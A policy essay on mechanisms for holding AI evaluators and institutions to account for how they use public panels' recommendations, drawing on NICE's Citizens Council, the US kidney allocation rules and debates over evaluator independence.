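The six panel members who wanted the health assistant to indicate when its answers are uncertain can write to the evaluator who dropped their criterion and argue that her reason is weak, but she can ignore the letter.

Holding an evaluator to account for what it did with the panel's recommendations requires, besides a good record, a named body that answers for the choice, a duty to explain it, a forum that can question the explanation, and a consequence if the explanation is bad. The forum could be a parliamentary committee, a court or the panel itself. The consequence could be a fine, but it could also be a hospital group refusing to rely on a test with unexplained changes, which would give the evaluator a good reason to explain them.

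In practice, accountability arrangements often lack consequences. Members of the French climate convention questioned ministers and graded the government's response, but the government faced no penalty for the low grades. The European Ombudsman can question the Commission but can't make it follow her suggestions.

### A deadline for answering every recommendation

An institution could promise to reply to each recommendation within, say, 90 days, stating whether it accepts it, accepts it with changes or rejects it, and why. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had something close to this since 2019. A permanent council of citizens chosen by lot picks topics for citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament has to discuss the recommendations with the assembly members and justify any rejection.

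For AI criteria, the institution should also name in its reply the test that covers each accepted recommendation, or explain why there is none. A reply such as "We will take this into account in our evaluation strategy" would not count as an answer.

A deadline for replies makes it hard to drop a recommendation silently, but it doesn't ensure good reasons for rejecting one. An official rushing to write many replies may say "not technically feasible" because it is an easy answer. Officials may also accept a recommendation in name and do something else, as the French government did with compostable packaging. So someone who understands the subject still has to read the replies.

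### NICE and its Citizens Council

The longest relevant record comes from medicine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to pay for. Its committees can estimate how many months a cancer drug adds to a patient's life, but that estimate does not determine whether those months should count for more because the patient is dying. According to *NICE and Fair?*, NICE acknowledged that it had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the social values of the people the NHS serves. It therefore set up a Citizens Council in 2002, whose members broadly represented the adult population.

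NICE chose the questions, usually after one of its advisory bodies had faced a value judgement. The council met in the style of a citizens' jury, and its views went into a report. According to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), NICE then published the report for comment, and its board discussed the report together with a summary of the comments. The council therefore had a named recipient for its reports and a regular place on that recipient's agenda, which few panels on AI have had.

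NICE's board drew on the council's work in *Social value judgements*, which it issued in 2005. The document's 13 principles endorsed or discouraged particular value judgements, and appraisal committees were supposed to follow them. In 2006 most council members wanted a "rule of rescue", under which the NHS would spend more than usual to save someone in immediate danger of death. NICE declined, but it explained publicly in the 2008 edition that money spent on rescues is money other patients don't get, which gave the members a reason they could dispute.

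It is harder to say how far the principles changed decisions about particular drugs, because general principles leave committees a lot of room for judgement, and committees also weigh clinical evidence, cost and expert advice. The principles probably mattered most in the early years, when committees had little else to guide them on ethical questions. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* reports that NICE later gave its committees increasingly specific instructions. Some of these systematically favoured certain groups, such as the terminally ill and people with rare diseases, and left committees less discretion.

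This kind of dilution is easy to miss because it doesn't require deleting a principle. As the specific rules settled more of the difficult cases, the general document settled fewer, and comparing its editions would not reveal the loss. A panel's criterion for an AI model could lose influence in the same way if an evaluator kept it in the rubric but added twenty others.

The latest report in NICE's collection of council reports dates from November 2015, and *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* finds no evidence that the council met after that year. It is unclear why the council ended, but it seems to have lapsed rather than been abolished. This was possible because the council met to answer questions from NICE, and NICE could stop asking them. In January 2020, NICE replaced *Social value judgements* with a new set of principles.

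NICE still consults the public through a newer programme, NICE Listens. According to NICE's *25 years of helping to get the best care to people fast*, the programme "expands and updates" the council's work. It held workshops on health inequalities with 28 members of the public in 2021, and in May 2025 NICE commissioned a public dialogue on how much the severity of a disease should count. But NICE decides when the programme is needed, so citizens can't insist on being consulted.

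NICE also doesn't fully control the thresholds it uses to judge whether a new medicine is worth its price. In December 2025 the government announced that it would raise them. NICE considers it right for the government to decide this in a taxpayer-funded health service, and says the change is meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. Voters can at least remove ministers over such a decision. But a panel that spends four days on how to weigh severity should know beforehand that someone else may change the threshold.

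### Sending the draft back

An evaluator could send draft criteria back to the panel, as the French lawyers did with their legal texts. Ideally, the draft would include a few replies marked against the criteria, because a person may approve the words "names a suitable human source" and then be surprised by which replies pass.

The 2023 experiments on guidelines for AI assistants included two further rounds with the public. As *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* explains, each run began with 200 to 300 Americans who learned about the topic, typed their views and voted on each other's. Software ranked each response by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, so a response with 90% support among the young and 50% among the old would score 0.5.

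GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked responses into draft clauses and estimated how strongly each response justified its clause. In one example, a clause about linking to reputable medical sources scored 0.8 for justification and the response behind it had a support score of 0.6, so the clause's final score was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The process usually produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organisers picked 7 to 15.

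Experts then revised the draft. Doctors found the phrase "trusted sources" too vague, so the organisers added an order of priority that starts with medical societies' guidelines and ends with a doctor's opinion. A second group of citizens commented on the new draft, and the organisers revised it again. Finally, another sample of about 1,000 people voted. The guidelines on medical advice got the least support and those on wars the most, while support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. Each two-week run cost about $10,000, which seems to cover recruiting participants but not the organisers' own time.

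That takes few resources, and the doctors' change is a good example of refinement that the public could check. But the organisers had already dropped at least half of the generated clauses before the experts or the second group saw a draft. If the first group's favourite idea was among them, a thousand new people could still have approved what was left. Only the original participants can say whether the text is what they asked for, even if a fresh sample shows that the wider public accepts it.

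The team recognises that the organisers' decisions could bias the result. The organisers also found the experts through their personal networks. The experiments were part of an OpenAI programme that did not require the company to adopt the guidelines, or to explain why if it didn't.

Going back to the original participants has problems too, because people move, lose interest or forget what they meant. Fewer than half of the French members reviewed the legal texts. An evaluator should therefore schedule and pay for the review session before the panel first meets.

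### Feeling heard

At the end of the 2023 dialogues, 79% of participants believed that the organisers would use their contributions appropriately, though most could not yet have known whether they would. Organisers like to report such figures, but a 2026 experiment gives good reason not to treat them as evidence that participants had influence.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, randomly assigned 181 American crowd workers to four groups. One group first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. Another used a display that charted interviewees by how likely they were to support a proposal and let users listen to recordings of their experiences. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

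Participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring, and giving domestic applicants priority over foreign ones. They then saw simulated decisions that went against their own votes. For people who saw the display, the researchers chose the profiles so that average support matched the announced result. Someone who favoured the minimum wage, for example, saw a group that leaned against it.

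| Effect of the display on | Size in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that one's input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Actual support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

These effects are for people who had not given an interview. An increase of 0.71 standard deviations would lift an average person to about the 76th percentile of trust, which is a large effect for a few minutes of listening. The effect on trust was much smaller among people who had given an interview, at about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and took defeat harder. If so, members of a real assembly, who spend four days deliberating, may be harder to console than crowd workers. However,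 each group had only 42 to 48 people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

Every democracy needs people who lose a vote to accept the result, and the researchers wanted to help them do so. They tested only losing outcomes because people scrutinise fairness most when they lose. That makes sense for an experiment, but it means nobody's input could have changed any decision, and trust still rose. Some participants suspected that the vote percentages weren't real. Hearing their own voice in the display reassured one of them, but this proved only that the profiles were genuine, not that the result was.

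An institution could use the same display after a real panel, ignore all its recommendations and still be rated highly for listening. Satisfaction survey results would be much the same whether or not the evaluator had rewritten the rubric. A panel may also change a test a great deal and still be angry because it lost on the point it cared about most.

Evidence of the panel's influence has to come from the test itself. Before the panel meets, the evaluator could write a complete rubric and pass mark and deposit them with a third party. Comparing them with the final version would show what changed, and the trace record should identify any changes that had other causes, such as a pilot. If nothing changed, the panel's recommendations would show whether it agreed with the evaluator or she ignored it.

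### An outside audit

An auditor could use the record linking the panel's recommendations to the finished test to judge whether each step preserved the recommendations' meaning. No established profession does this for AI criteria. The closest equivalent is the growing business of independent model evaluation. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions there about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

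Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators who work inside them, make their payment depend on their findings, or retaliate over unflattering reports. It cites the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice.

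SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, co-developed AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies AEF-1 in its own work. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and writing, and discloses who paid and which version of the model it could use. Developers see a report before it is published and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove bad results. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

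*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes through AEF-1 clause by clause and finds large gaps. One question on the standard's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, the answer to the checklist question was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

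AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, but the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. A reader of the assessment would want to know about that stake, although it doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

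A longer list of questions would easily close most of these gaps, but access is a harder problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who wants to keep her access has a reason to be lenient, even if she owns no shares and has never worked in the industry.

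The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now run the tests themselves or choose who does. This slightly overstates companies' control, since government institutes also test models, but it is sensible to make evaluators' income independent of developers' goodwill. Whoever funds the clearinghouse would have influence over it, so its board would also need oversight.

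Even a fully independent evaluator can apply the wrong criteria. AEF-1 protects the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, and the forum's letter calls for several organisations with deep technical expertise. Neither requires that the public have a say in what evaluators test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people.

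Evaluators are independent so that developers can't influence their own grades. A panel that sets a limit on missed emergencies doesn't threaten that independence, but an evaluator might still reject the limit on the grounds that nobody may interfere with her methods.

Somebody also has to act on the auditor's report. Apollo Research cautions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. An audit may likewise achieve little if it finds three recommendations missing from a test and the institution keeps using that test.

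### A right to challenge a criterion

NICE again provides the best precedent. *Use of Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* lists three grounds for appeal in NICE's original design: that NICE had acted unfairly or broken its own procedure, that its guidance was perverse in light of the evidence, or that it had exceeded its legal powers. NICE also published committee members' names on its website, so appellants knew who had made the recommendation.

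The six members whose criterion was dropped might be able to appeal on the second ground, with a statistician's help. But if the evaluator had written only that she preferred the other meaning of "unsure", none of the three grounds would clearly fit. A right of appeal for panels therefore needs a fourth ground, that a criterion departs from the recommendation without an adequate reason.

Commenting on a draft takes less effort than filing an appeal. *NICE medical technologies guidance* describes a month of public consultation on each draft. The committee considered every comment and sometimes revised the guidance extensively. Appeals can then be reserved for disputes that comments don't settle.

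Companies are likely to use both routes more than citizens do, since they have lawyers and a lot to lose. A developer whose model fails could challenge one criterion after another until the model is obsolete. Keeping each criterion in force during its appeal would remove most of the benefit of stalling, but it would be unfair to a developer who turns out to be right.

### How objections changed the US kidney rules

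Public objections can change a formula, though it may take years. Far more Americans need a kidney than donors can supply, and the national transplant network ranks the candidates by published rules, whose history David Robinson tells in *Voices in the Code* (2022). In the early 2000s, the rules relied heavily on waiting time, so a young donor's kidney could go to a patient with only a few years to live. A committee began reviewing the rules around 2004, and by 2007 it was considering a score based on how many extra years of life a transplant would give each candidate.

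The score would have produced more years of life, but it would have moved kidneys away from older patients. Patients and doctors objected, and the committee dropped it. In 2011 the committee suggested giving most kidneys to people within 15 years of the donor's age, and federal officials warned that this could be illegal age discrimination. The rules that took effect in December 2014 use predicted survival mainly for the best fifth of kidneys, which go first to the fifth of candidates likely to live longest with a transplant. They also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps people whose doctors were slow to put them on the list.

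This case had all the parts of accountability. The network had to publish its proposals and take comments, the federal health department supervised it, and a rule that broke the law was unlikely to survive. The public could also argue about simulations of who would gain and lose, which made a statistical formula much easier to discuss.

The process took about ten years, though, and patients kept waiting under rules that almost everyone wanted to change. Most participants also had a direct stake or a professional interest, so it is hard to know what a random sample of Americans would have chosen. They might have given more weight to fairness and less to years of life, or the reverse. A citizens' panel could have answered that question in a few days, but the hearings were better for finding out whom a formula would hurt.

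### A date for revision

AI evaluators can't take ten years, but they also can't treat a criterion as permanent. The second edition of *Social value judgements* came out after three years and then stayed in place for more than eleven while NICE's methods changed. If the health panel's pass mark expired after two years unless a panel renewed it, the evaluator would have to convene a panel or admit that the mark no longer had public backing.

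Reviews held only on fixed dates can come too late. In 2022 the kidney network banned a race-based adjustment that had made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, and it later gave affected patients credit for lost waiting time. No review date had been set with that problem in mind. A revision clause should therefore also let new evidence trigger an early review.

Each revision of the rubric gives companies another chance to lobby, and by then the original panel members are no longer involved, while the companies' representatives still are. The evaluator should start each revision from the panel's original wording, not the latest rubric, or small departures from it will accumulate.

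### The Citizens' Track and its docking points

These mechanisms all assume that an institution has agreed to receive a panel's recommendations. The Citizens' Track campaigns for such agreements internationally. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the campaign's white paper came out on 6 July 2026, for the opening of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The authors come from the university, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the ISWE Foundation.

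*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Davies, asks leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where they hear and consider what public deliberations around the world have produced. It asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that link them to global meetings. It also calls for stronger accountability through measures including "community audit". The campaign is targeting the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

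The Citizens' Track on AI lists about thirty supporting organisations, with Connected by Data as interim secretariat. In September 2026 the Track was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It has made proposals and organised people, but it hasn't yet shown that a docking point changes a decision.

A docking point would solve a real problem, because many panels have no specific body to report to. But the demand in the summary is that leaders "hear, consider and engage with" the evidence, and a minister can do all three in one short meeting. A deadline for a written reply would make the demand stronger. The docking point's location also matters, because the UN dialogue doesn't write test items. A recommendation about how a chatbot should answer would be better sent to a testing institute, the EU's AI Office or a standards committee.

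### What each mechanism would catch

The table matches the mechanisms to the eight points at which public input gets lost.

| Point of loss | Mechanism most likely to catch it | How the loss could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | None, unless citizens choose the topic | Members don't miss a question that nobody raised |
| Choosing experts and speaking time | None after the event | An audit can count minutes but can't rerun the discussion |
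| Summarising | Return of the draft to the same participants | Few take part, or the summary is too smooth to reveal the gap |
| Selecting what to test | Deadline with a reply to every recommendation | The institution calls a recommendation untestable and nobody checks |
| Measuring something easier | Independent audit, with sample replies | The auditor sees the rubric but not how markers apply it |
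| Reweighting | Audit that recalculates the result with the panel's weights | The panel never gave any weights |
| Leaving out a threshold | Right to challenge | The appeal body accepts "acceptable" as a standard |
| Ignoring the result | Right to challenge, if it covers decisions as well as criteria | The decision is voluntary or secret |

Scheduled revision gives people another chance to find losses that the other mechanisms missed. It also deals with a ninth kind of loss, in which a criterion was right when the panel wrote it but is now out of date. It isn't in the table because it doesn't target any one of the kinds of loss listed there.

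An institution that can afford only two of the five measures should probably choose the deadline and the return of the draft. Both cost little, and they cover the steps where whole recommendations are lost. Audits and appeals cost more and depend on a good record, so they make the most sense for tests that decide whether a product may be sold or whether a government may buy it.

Some losses would escape all five. If members and evaluators share a misunderstanding, for example about what a model can do, the members will approve the draft and the auditor will find that it matches the recommendations. If a lobbyist persuades an evaluator over the phone and the evaluator writes down a plausible technical reason, the auditor will have no record of the lobbying. People who never answered the invitation won't be there to point out that their view is missing.

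The earliest losses are the hardest to undo. The Swiss assembly could receive a prompt, honest and well-argued reply to each of its 19 proposals even if no one wrote a test of how a model answers its users.
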